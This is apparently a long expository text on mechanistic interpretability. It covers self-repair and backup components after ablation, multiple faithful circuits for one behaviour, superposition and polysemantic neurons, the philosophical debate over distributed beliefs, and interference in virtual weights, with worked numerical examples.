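"The Hydra Effect" used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. For each prompt, the researchers ablated one whole layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, then compared the direct effect of every later layer before and after. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLP layers also compensated. They normally lower the logit of the leading token, but they lowered it less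 when the attention layer that had raised it was ablated. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit, so a layer with a direct effect of 1 would show an ablation effect of about 0.3.

Whether 0.3 understates what the layer did depends on the cause. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with an output y = x + f, where x is what a component writes and f is a later component's response to it. If f is always −x, the later component cancels x, and y is zero with or without x. If f is zero while x is intact and takes x's original value when x is removed, y also stays the same, but x supplied all of it in the normal run. Ablation shows no effect in both cases. For erasure, this fairly describes the component's net influence, and the direct effect is misleading. For a true backup, ablation misses a component that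 produced the whole output.

### How much of the repair is normalization?

Those two studies covered narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several model families on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion weights. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

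They had expected later heads and MLP layers to do nearly all of it, but some came from the final layer normalization, which divides the stream by a number S proportional to its length. If nothing else responds to the ablation and S′ is the new divisor, then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream usually shortens the stream, so the divisor S′ is smaller than S and every remaining term grows. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Losing the head's term lowers the logit by 0.51, but the 2 percent change in the divisor raises it by 0.30. The net loss is 0.21, less than half of the head's direct effect.

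Normalization made up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers, on the tokens where the head mattered most. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication because the fractions behind it were often extreme, and they had to cap them between 0 and 100 percent. The effect also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in the smaller Pythia-160M, inserting an output from other text shrank the normalization divisor on 91 percent of such tokens, while inserting zeros shrank it on all of them.

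A few neurons in the last MLP layer accounted for much of the remaining repair. In Llama-7B, the neuron that contributed most to the repair compensated for at least 10 percent of a head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. Most of these neurons had been partly erasing the head's output, and they stopped when that output was removed. The neurons involved varied by prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16 percent of the tokens tested.

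### Dormant backups or standing counterweights

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. On their account, the later component was already counteracting the earlier one, and removing the earlier one reduces that counteraction rather than switching on something new.

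They tested this on four newer models with 7 to 9 billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judged statements true or false, and each statement had a partner that differed only in the asserted fact. In every model, one or two neurons, the "core", carried slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to a series of values between the one for the statement and the one for its partner. On this scale, λ is +1 for the normal value, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the partner's value. For a later component r, they found that its contribution E to the verdict follows a straight line:

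E_r = own_r + γ_r · λ

A component that responds only to a failure would stay flat over part of the range and then rise. Of 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative, meaning the component counteracts the core. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results at two others well, explaining 65 to 91 percent of the variance, depending on the model. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the method could test followed the line, all with negative slopes.

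Normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the response, far below Rushing and Nanda's figure. But the interventions differ, since removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream vector, while swapping a neuron's value for its counterpart need not. Gong and colleagues found an intermediate effect on the indirect-object task, where the backup heads kept about 80 percent of the growth in their importance with the normalization divisors frozen.

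Some of Gong and colleagues' measurements fit the counterweight account, although they describe the backups as dormant. The eight backup heads already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, and their contribution grew step by step as more name movers were removed. But almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short stretch, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule out other smooth curves. Their evidence for newer models also comes from a single task with a one-word answer.

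It is still unclear why training produces self-repair. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent occasionally breaks components during training, which would have an effect like dropout. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers correct whatever errors remain in the answer held in the stream, so a later head can do a job that an earlier one left undone. As evidence, they gave the backup heads the stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began to copy names. They also note that induction heads don't seem to be repaired, which counts against this explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a theoretical result that doesn't require components to break during training. When data has a hierarchical structure, gradient descent favours symmetric solutions that spread predictive power over several components, so others can compensate for the loss of any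 one.

### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

Redundancy also raises doubts about whether any circuit is the only one that explains an answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether the usual interpretability tests single out one explanation. They borrow the concept of identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data single out one set of parameters.

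To answer this exhaustively, they trained MLPs small enough to check every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, for example "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The researchers tested the two usual strategies:

- Find a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour, then interpret it. Many sub-networks computed XOR without error, and a single sub-network allowed several consistent assignments of logic gates to neurons.
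- Start with an algorithm and look for neurons that match its variables. A perfect match means that changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching neurons. The network perfectly matched both algorithms tested, each in several places.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so these tests are easier to pass than they would be in a language model, but there are reasons to expect the same result at scale. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same task. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with the size of the network that many of them must produce nearly the same sum, and if the right answer leads by a comfortable margin, small differences in the sum don't change the answer. Suppose 20 components contribute 0.1 each and the answer needs more than 1. Any 11 of them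 are enough, which gives 167,960 different circuits, each of which fails if any component is removed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also cites earlier work on Llama-2 7B in which several parallel circuits produced the answer during step-by-step reasoning.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, exhaustively checked small groups of neurons in three pretrained models with 1 to 2 billion weights. The questions took two steps, such as getting from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to the answer, Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from the simpler question about the main character. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer ("Simba" in this example). Overwriting 12 random neurons never had this effect.

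Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Between one and eight neurons were enough to switch the answer, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch it. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer's logit had led by less than 4, but in only 4 of the 13 cases with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, but the pattern makes sense because a narrow lead takes fewer neurons to overturn. Here different subsets can each break an answer, which is a different kind of non-uniqueness from that in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, where different circuits can each produce one.

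How much this matters depends on what an explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour or let us control it, which several explanations can do equally well. They also discuss stricter criteria for those who think understanding requires a single explanation, and the option of combining several kinds of test.

Another reply is that the location of a computation can vary while the algorithm stays the same. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights through training. On the indirect-object task, the heads filling particular roles changed, but the overall algorithm did not. This supports claims such as "the model detects the repeated name and copies the other one" more than it supports claims about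 particular heads.

Models can also use different algorithms for the same task. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on a symbolic version of the task. A model with one layer and two heads solved it by adding the heads' outputs. One head raised the scores of both names, and the other raised the right name's score and lowered the wrong one's. A model with two layers of one head each instead passed information from the first head to the second. So correct answers alone don't reveal the algorithm, although these were separate models, not two circuits in the same one. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible choices in the analysis and reports that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable. Someone who files one of these circuits with a regulator as the explanation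 is making a claim that a different reasonable analysis would contradict.

### Which claims survive

The clearest mistake is to conclude that a part does little because removing it changed little. Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact model, a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and zero ablation effect as an irrelevant component, so no score based on these quantities can distinguish them. Adding up the effects of single ablations also fails, as the factor of 1.9 for the name movers and their backups shows.

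A large effect from a single ablation is better evidence than a small one, because self-repair usually makes effects smaller. Rushing and Nanda add that a few components matter far more than the rest, so most of those few would still be included in a circuit even if repair hid much of their effect. Borderline components could be wrongly included or left out. A large effect also doesn't show what a component is for. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a model answered questions about capital cities, which reduced the right answer's lead by 27 percent. Replacing the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The neurons supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs, but apparently no information about the city in question.

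Claims about groups of components are more reliable than claims about single components. Wang and colleagues' version of the completeness test requires a circuit and the full model to respond alike whenever we remove the same components from both. An explanation that names only one of two interchangeable circuits fails this test.

Trying every group is impractical, but a known circuit narrows the search. Gong and colleagues remove its main components, then ablate each remaining head in turn to see whether its effect has grown. On the indirect-object task, this ranked a known backup above another randomly chosen head 94 percent of the time, against 67 percent for the best score from the intact model. Removing other groups of three heads that did similar damage gave about 40 percent, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just on the amount of damage. The evidence beyond this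 task is weaker. In twelve further tests, the average rank correlation between the growth in a head's effect and the repair it carried out was only 0.12.

Removing components at random is another way to expose redundancy. Suppose that, before ablating a component of the overdetermined network, we remove each of the other two with probability one half. Each component is then decisive when exactly one of the others remains, which happens half the time. This also detects a backup that is active only when the main component is missing.

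Random removal can still miss rare combinations. When Wang and colleagues removed random groups or whole classes of heads, their circuit responded much like the full model. But a search for the worst group found one whose removal made the two differ by 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. Large removals also put the model into states that never occurred in training, where its behaviour may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

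The choice of units affects all of these tests. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of large components are consistent across examples of a task, but use largely the same MLP layers for unrelated tasks. It finds that circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task, but vary from one example to the next. *Certified Circuits* (2026) also cites evidence that circuits can change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts.

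## Distributed representation, polysemantic neurons and superposition

Every test described so far tries to attribute the answer to heads and neurons. Engineers specify these parts when they build a transformer, but nothing in training requires each part to represent only one thing. Suppose a neuron activates strongly on both opening quotation marks and French surnames. A large ablation effect would show that the neuron matters, but not which of its two roles mattered. Researchers have three terms for this mismatch between parts and what they represent, and often use them interchangeably, although they mean different things.

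### Three notions that come apart

The terms are easiest to define if features correspond to directions, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, assume. Each feature i has a direction W_i, a list of m numbers, one for each unit. If n features are present with strengths x₁ to x_n, the units' activations are

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + x_nW_n

A later layer can read feature i back out by taking the dot product of h with W_i.

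- A representation is distributed if a typical feature's direction has several nonzero entries and each unit takes part in several features. In the opposite case, a local code, every feature has a unit to itself.
- A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things.
- A representation is in superposition if it holds more features than there are dimensions (n > m). The directions then can't all be perpendicular, so reading out one feature picks up some of the others. This is called interference. In matrix terms, the table of dot products WᵀW has no inverse.

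Suppose two neurons represent two features, cat and car, in a rotated code. The first neuron's activation is 0.71 × (cat + car) and the second's is 0.71 × (cat − car). A cat alone gives (0.71, 0.71), a car alone gives (0.71, −0.71), and both together give (1.41, 0). The code is distributed and both neurons are polysemantic, but there is no superposition because the two features' directions are perpendicular. Taking the dot product of the activations with each direction recovers both features exactly, even when both are present.

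Superposition can also occur without distribution. For example, one neuron could take the value +1 for a cat and −1 for a car. It holds two features in one dimension, but neither is spread over several neurons. Superposition always makes some neuron respond to more than one feature, because there are more features than neurons. But a neuron can respond to several features without superposition, as the rotated code shows.

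| Code | Distributed | Polysemantic | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per feature | no | no | no |
| Cat and car on two rotated axes | yes | yes | no |
| Cat and car as +1 and −1 on one neuron | no | yes | yes |
| Three features on two neurons, 120 degrees apart | yes | yes | yes |

Trained networks often spread a representation across many units. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, NETtalk, an early network that learned to pronounce written English, developed two characteristic patterns across all its hidden units, one for vowels and one for consonants. It had no single hidden unit for either.

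Polysemanticity also depends on what the observer counts as unrelated. A network can multiply two numbers using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, with some neurons that respond to x + y and others to x − y. Someone who varied x and y separately would conclude that each neuron mixes two features, although the computation uses their sum and difference. Elhage and colleagues found it hard to define a feature. They tentatively defined it as any property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and concede that this is slightly circular.

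### Three features in two dimensions

The last row of the table is the smallest case in which all three notions apply. Place the directions of three features 120 degrees apart:

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The three feature vectors each have length 1, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. If only feature 1 is present, the two neurons have activations (1, 0) and the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, a nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into 1, 0 and 0, the correct values. Features 2 and 3 work the same way, so two neurons can store three features without error if only one is present at a time.

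If features 1 and 2 are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. After the ReLU, both appear at half their true strength. If all three features are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0), the same as when none are present.

The first neuron responds to all three features, with an activation of 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the others. (A neuron can't be negative after a ReLU, but adding 1 to both neurons' inputs would keep them above zero and preserve the code.) An activation of 0.5 could mean that feature 1 is present alone at half strength, or that it is present at full strength together with feature 2 or feature 3, so we can't attribute the neuron's activity to any one feature. We need the activations of both neurons to distinguish these three cases.

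Ablation has the same problem. Setting the first neuron to zero erases feature 1 and lowers the readouts of features 2 and 3 from 1 to 0.75. Setting the second to zero leaves feature 1 intact but makes features 2 and 3 indistinguishable, because either one now gives a readout of 0.25 for both.

The choice of axes is arbitrary here. If we rotate all three directions by 10 degrees, both neurons respond to all three features, but the dot products between directions, and therefore the readouts, stay the same. The residual stream also has no special axes. In an MLP layer, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to align with neurons during training. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis.

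Features don't always align with individual neurons, even when there is an incentive for them to. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five such neurons on ten features. When each feature was present at least half the time, the most important features each got their own neuron. When each was present at most 4 percent of the time, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so if no two features share a pair, every neuron helps represent four features. If neurons A, B, C and D are equally active, the features present could be the ones represented by AB and CD, by AC and BD, or by AD and BC.

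### Why rare features make packing pay

Suppose each of our three features is present independently with probability p, always at full strength, and we add up the squared errors of the three readouts. A network could give two features a neuron each and always guess the average for the third. Its expected error is p(1 − p). The triangle makes errors only when features coincide, and its expected error is

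1.5p²(1 − p) + 3p³

The two errors are equal at p = 1/3. At p = 1/2, the triangle's error is more than twice that of the network that drops a feature, and at p = 1/100 it is 65 times smaller. The error from dropping a feature is roughly proportional to how often that feature occurs, while the error from packing is roughly proportional to how often two features occur together, which is far less often when features are rare.

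*Toy Models of Superposition* was the first unambiguous demonstration of superposition in trained networks, as far as its authors knew. The paper trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. With five features of varying importance and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when all five were always present. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

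The nonlinearity is essential. For a network without one, Elhage and colleagues give the loss approximately as

L ≈ Σ_i I_i(1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_(i≠j) I_j(W_j · W_i)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i. The first sum is the cost of features the network fails to represent, and the second is the cost of interference. In this case it never pays to represent more features than there are dimensions. A ReLU changes the second sum, because it removes negative interference entirely when only one feature is present. The triangle has only negative interference. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon have a positive dot product of 0.31, and the trained networks learned a small negative bias that cuts off this noise.

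The same loss helps explain which features share neurons. It was lowest when features that tend to occur together had perpendicular directions and features that never occurred together had opposite ones. If this carries over to language models, the things a polysemantic neuron responds to may look unrelated because they seldom appear in the same text.

Many features of language are very rare. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models know about people with only a modest public presence, who presumably come up in far fewer than one in a million tokens. This rarity greatly increases the number of features a model can represent, but there is a limit. A result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, implies that the number of recoverable features per dimension grows at most in proportion to 1/(−p ln p), where p is the fraction of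 the time each feature is present. Up to a constant factor, the limit is about 4 features per dimension when each is present a tenth of the time and 145 when each is present a thousandth of the time.

Training settings also affect how much packing occurs. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), a toy model with 1,000 features represented the more frequent ones better. Most features' directions had a length near 1, meaning the model represented the feature, or near 0, meaning it did not. Changing the strength of weight decay, a standard part of training that pulls weights toward zero, changed the fraction of features the model represented.

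None of this establishes how much superposition a large language model contains. The experimenters chose the features in the toy models, but nobody has a list of the features in GPT-2. The main evidence from real networks is that, like the toy models, they contain polysemantic neurons, often in the same layer as neurons that respond to a single feature. But a rotated code would also produce polysemantic neurons, even without superposition, and some researchers argued in 2026 that the field had misdiagnosed superposition.

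### Storing features and computing with them

A network that only stores features and reads them back computes nothing new, so Elhage and colleagues tested whether networks can also compute in superposition. They trained networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. The exact method needs two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features this way. Each neuron represented a single feature when features were always present, but when each feature was present in one in a thousand inputs, all the neurons were highly polysemantic and the networks still gave useful approximations.

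At intermediate levels, many neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and several secondary features with small weights. Such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from its primary feature, so anyone who looked only at those would think the neuron represented just that feature. But a secondary feature may be responsible for a moderate activation.

The trained networks also contained a way of controlling interference, which Elhage and colleagues call asymmetric superposition. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂), and its outgoing weights are 0.5 to the first output and 2 to the second. If x₂ = −1 and x₁ = 0, the second output correctly gets 1 and the first gets only 0.25 by mistake. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first output correctly gets 1, but the second gets 4 by mistake. In this case, a second neuron pushes the second output well below zero, and the final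 ReLU sets it to zero. The second neuron corrects a side effect of the first, though it would seem to suppress feature 2 if examined alone.

Later theory treats storage and computation as separate problems, and models computation with small Boolean operations, such as testing whether two features are both present. The triangle allows this test. When features 1 and 2 are both present, h points directly away from W₃, so a later neuron can compute "1 and 2" as

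ReLU(−2W₃ · h − 1)

This gives 1 if both are present and 0 if only one is. Of the eight combinations of the three features, it fails only on the one where all three are present. But testing every pair this way takes three neurons, one more than it took to store the features. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs. A layer may therefore be able to store far more features than the next layer can combine.

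### The argument of Ramsey, Stich and Garon

Philosophers had already asked whether one can say which part of a distributed network's knowledge produced an output. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if a certain type of neural network is the right model of human memory, then beliefs do not exist. They took no position on whether it is the right model.

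Their example is Inspector Clouseau, who hears a butler say he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to infer that the butler is lying. People ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which belief led him to that inference, or whether both did.

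For contrast, the three philosophers trained Network A, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output, to judge 16 sentences such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs" as true or false. It also gave the right answers for two sentences outside its training set, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales". Their argument runs as follows:

1. Common sense treats beliefs as separate states, each with its own content, which can cause one conclusion and play no part in another. They call this propositional modularity.
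2. In Network A, no unit, weight or group of them represents a single proposition. Each helps to encode many.
3. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether the representation of one particular proposition helped cause an output.
4. If human memory works like Network A, nothing in it fits the common-sense description of a belief.
5. When a new theory has nothing that resembles an old theory's entities, we conclude that they never existed, as chemists did with phlogiston. So there are no beliefs.

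To support step 2, they trained Network B on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no single difference could be identified as the new fact, whereas in a conventional database one could point to the added entry. They also argued that the networks that store "Dogs have fur" share no feature that can be stated in terms of units and weights, and that these networks therefore don't form a scientific kind.

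Ramsey and colleagues considered the objection that a discrete code might be hidden in the network, just as a sentence in a computer's memory can be scattered over many addresses and still be erased on its own. They conceded that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but put the burden of proof on their critics. They also responded to the suggestion that the belief is the pattern of activation that a sentence produces on the four hidden units. They replied that beliefs last for years, while a pattern lasts only while the network processes the sentence. This reply matters less for language models, because attribution on a single prompt concerns such temporary states.

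### Which step the replies deny

Most replies target the inference from step 2 to step 3. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that Network A has no discrete part for each proposition but denies that a representation must be a discrete part to be a cause. Geneticists say that a gene causes sickle cell anaemia, and that can be true even if the molecules that make up the gene are not a natural unit in biochemistry.

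In *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology* (1994), Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel argue against the same inference. They think it assumes that when the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation they encode is active too. As a counterexample, they built a network for which this is false. According to Egan, one can add or delete a single representation in this network, although each is distributed.

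A network with two inputs, one output, no hidden units and weights (2, 1) illustrates the principle. The input a = (1, 1) gives 3, and the input b = (1, −1) gives 1. We can write the weights as a sum of two memories, (1.5, 1.5) for a and (0.5, −0.5) for b. Both weights take part in both memories, but on input a the second memory contributes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to the output. Deleting that memory changes both weights but leaves the response to a at 3, so the question described as senseless in step 3 has a definite answer here.

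It has one because a and b are perpendicular. The input (1, 0) is halfway between them and gives 2, of which 1.5 comes from the first memory and 0.5 from the second. Overlap between stored items threatens their separate causal roles, but spreading each item over many weights does not. A defender of Ramsey and colleagues could answer that the discrete items in the example are the two directions, and that these are no longer distributed once we use them as axes. That seems right, but the directions are then the kind of hidden discrete code that Ramsey and colleagues say would undermine their argument if it were discovered.

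The philosopher Andy Clark also denies step 3, but for a different reason. Stich reports in *Do True Believers Exist?* that Clark rejects the demand for discrete states in step 1 but agrees that individual beliefs must be able to act as causes. Clark identifies which belief caused an action with the but-for test, under which a belief is a cause if the action wouldn't have happened without it. If I dial 999 after seeing a car crash, my belief that there was a crash passes this test, unlike my belief that cats have fur.

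Stich objects that the test fails when there is a backup, as it does for Suzy and Billy. If Clouseau reasoned from his belief about the train but would otherwise have remembered that the hotel was closed, the test wrongly rules out the belief about the train as a cause. Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual cause could handle this by holding fixed the fact that Clouseau didn't think of the hotel. But to do that in a network, we need to know which of its states amounts to thinking of the hotel, and according to step 2 there is no such state.

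Paul Smolensky, a leading theorist of such networks, denies the supporting claim that networks with the same belief have nothing in common. Smolensky (1988), *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, argues that a network's numerical variables stand for fine-grained features below the level of the concepts people consciously use. In reply to Ramsey and colleagues, he argued that a theory at this level can still describe what such networks share. For example, if an output above 2 means "true" in the two-weight network, every version that judges a to be true has weights that add up to more than 2, however else they differ. The condition is more complicated for networks with hidden units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Laakso and Cottrell in which networks with different structures, trained on the same task, developed strongly similar patterns of activation.

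Stich himself came to doubt step 5. He argues that even if common sense is wrong about beliefs in many ways, it doesn't follow that there are none. His doubt doesn't affect the dispute about attribution, which depends on steps 2 and 3.

### Units of the architecture and units of meaning

The strongest version of step 3 is therefore false. Information can be distributed and still have an identifiable effect. But when it is distributed, we can't infer a claim about a feature from a claim about a neuron, because neurons and features need not coincide. If ablating a neuron in the rotated code changes the answer, the neuron was necessary, but we can't tell from this whether the cat feature or the car feature was necessary.

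Without superposition, a change of axes solves the problem, though the right axes may be difficult to find. Once we know the cat direction, we can remove everything along it from the activations, and the readout for car is still exactly 1.

With superposition, no choice of axes gives every feature its own axis. If we remove everything along W₁ in the triangle, features 2 and 3 drop to 0.75, so even ablating the right direction damages other features. The activations also don't always determine which features are present. The activations (0.25, 0.43) could come from features 1 and 2 at half strength, or from both at full strength with feature 3 at half strength. To choose between these, we have to assume something about the input, usually that as few features as possible are present. Sparse autoencoders, which are used to find feature directions in a dense model's activations, rely on this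 kind of assumption. If it fails on a prompt, we could measure every neuron's effect correctly and still credit the answer to the wrong feature.

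## Why connections cannot simply be read off the weights

Even if we knew the direction of every feature in a model, and could therefore tell exactly which features were active on any prompt, we would still need to know how those features affect one another and the answer. Patching measures these effects only on the prompts we test. The weights look like a better source because they are the same on every prompt, so a circuit read from them would apply to all text.

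### Virtual weights

Two neurons in different layers have no weight of their own between them, because they interact through the residual stream. If neuron a has an activation of s and outgoing weights o_a, it adds s · o_a to the stream. A later neuron b takes the dot product of the stream with its incoming weights i_b, so a's share of b's input is

i_b · (s o_a) = s (i_b · o_a)

The number i_b · o_a is the virtual weight from a to b, a term Elhage and colleagues introduced. If we replace i_b with a token's unembedding column, we get the virtual weight from a to that token's logit. We can do the same with feature directions. A connection through an attention head also has a virtual weight, with the head's value and output matrices multiplied in between, but the connection's effect also depends on how much the head attends to the source. Layer normalization aside, a virtual weight is the same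 for every prompt.

### Why unrelated features end up connected

A virtual weight is zero only if the two vectors are perpendicular, and a narrow stream has no room for enough perpendicular vectors. Take the three features in two dimensions from the previous section, 120 degrees apart, and suppose that the next layer should simply copy each feature to its own output. The ideal table of connections has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The actual virtual weights are:

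| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Output 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Output 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

We know the features perfectly here, and six of the nine connections still have nothing to do with the task.

The same happens whenever n features pass through m dimensions and n is larger than m, because the table of virtual weights has a rank of at most m, while the ideal table has a rank of n. If the wanted weights all equal 1, the squares of the unwanted ones must add up to at least n²/m − n. For the triangle this minimum is 1.5, which is exactly the total for its six unwanted weights, each with a square of 0.25. With 4,096 features and 256 dimensions, the unwanted weights have a root mean square of at least 0.06, and each output has 4,095 of them.

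Many of these connections remain after training because they rarely matter. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) writes the interference between two features as the product of how much they overlap geometrically, how often they are active together, and how strongly. Some overlaps are even useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) points out that correlated features can reinforce each other's readouts, since each is evidence for the other.

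Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied the unhelpful connections in small trained networks. They trained the same network twice from different random starting points. The useful virtual weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic version, which had to compress a sparse table of connections between 128 features into 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off on size could separate them.

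The problem also appears in larger models. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied an 18-layer model and found that, for a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest virtual weights led to features with no clear connection to games. The connections made more sense after they rescaled each one by how strongly the two features were active together. But this correction handles inhibition badly. If one feature reliably keeps another switched off, the two are never active together, so the correction discards the inhibitory weight between them.

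### A language model written out in full

In the toy networks, the experimenters knew which connections the task required. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary English text and code. The model has four attention heads, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million weights. They left out layer normalization, so every virtual weight is an exact product of matrices.

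The inputs are 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, and the outputs are 4,096 logits. Since MLP neurons tend to be polysemantic, the researchers replaced the MLP layer with 4,096 features from a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate it with few features active at a time. They added the transcoder's remaining error back at each token, so the rewritten model gives the same outputs as the original. Its virtual weights fall into six families:

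| Connection | Size of the table | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input to logit | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21 million |
| Input to feature | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21 million |
| Feature to logit | 4,096 × 4,096 | 17 million |
| Input to logit through a head | 5,120 × 4,096, for each of 4 heads | 84 million |
| Input to feature through a head | 5,120 × 4,096, for each of 4 heads | 84 million |
| Query input to key input | 5,120 × 5,120, for each of 4 heads | 105 million |

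The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of weights in the original.

The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model completes by predicting `E` after `IN`. Three paths contribute to the logits. The direct path from the current token and position raises the logit of ` Mrs` most, the attention path raises `ely` most, and the MLP path raises `ATION` most. `E` is not the top token for any of these paths, but its total logit is high because all three raise it somewhat.

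The largest virtual weight from the token `IN` to any logit is the one to `utions`. In the training data, `utions` never follows `IN`, so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. Someone who looked at the largest weights to find out what the model learned about `IN` would therefore start with a connection that matches nothing in the training data.

Training can't easily remove the virtual weight from `IN` to `utions`, because the same 256 numbers in the embedding of `IN` determine its virtual weights to all 4,096 logits. Changing those numbers to lower the weight to `utions` would also change the weights to many other tokens. The gain would be tiny anyway, since the other paths already keep `utions` improbable.

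### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse:

fisher(w) = ½ E[Var_p(a)] = ½ E[aᵀFa], with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here a lists what the weight adds to each logit, p contains the model's output probabilities, and E is the average over text. Var_p(a) is the variance of these additions when each token counts in proportion to its probability, so it is zero if the weight raises every logit by the same amount. The whole expression approximates the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the weight. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, given here in nats.

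For a weight w that affects only the logit of token j, the formula reduces to

fisher(w) = ½ w² E[s² p_j(1 − p_j)]

where s is the activation of the source. Suppose a token has a virtual weight of 2 to a continuation with a probability of one in a million, and a virtual weight of 0.5 to one with a probability of 20 percent. Whenever the token is present, the first weight scores 0.000002 and the second 0.02. The smaller weight is 10,000 times as effective.

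For weights that lead to a feature, the researchers compute what the feature's activation would have been without each weight. This also credits weights that keep a feature switched off, which the earlier correction missed.

Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when we ablate the weight. It is positive if the weight improves predictions and negative if it harms them. For a weight to a single logit j, where t is the token that actually comes next,

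helpfulness(w) = E[log(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw · 1(j = t)]

The last term counts only when j is the right token. In the example above, removing the weight of 0.5 raises the loss by 0.42 nats when its continuation is right and lowers it by 0.08 when it is wrong, so the weight helps if that continuation follows more than about 16 percent of the time. The last term never applies to the weight from `IN` to `utions`, so that weight can only raise the loss.

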